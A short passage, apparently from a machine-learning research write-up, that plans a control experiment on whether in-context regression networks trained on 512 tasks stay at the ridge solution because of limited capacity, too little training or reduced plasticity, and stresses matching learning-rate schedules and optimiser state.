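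If the second network imitates dMMSE well and keeps doing so during ordinary training, limited capacity cannot be why networks with 512 tasks stay at ridge. The cause could still be too little training or a network's reduced ability to change. Both networks would need the same learning-rate schedule and fresh optimiser averages when ordinary training begins, so that a difference in speed isn't mistaken for an effect of the starting point.
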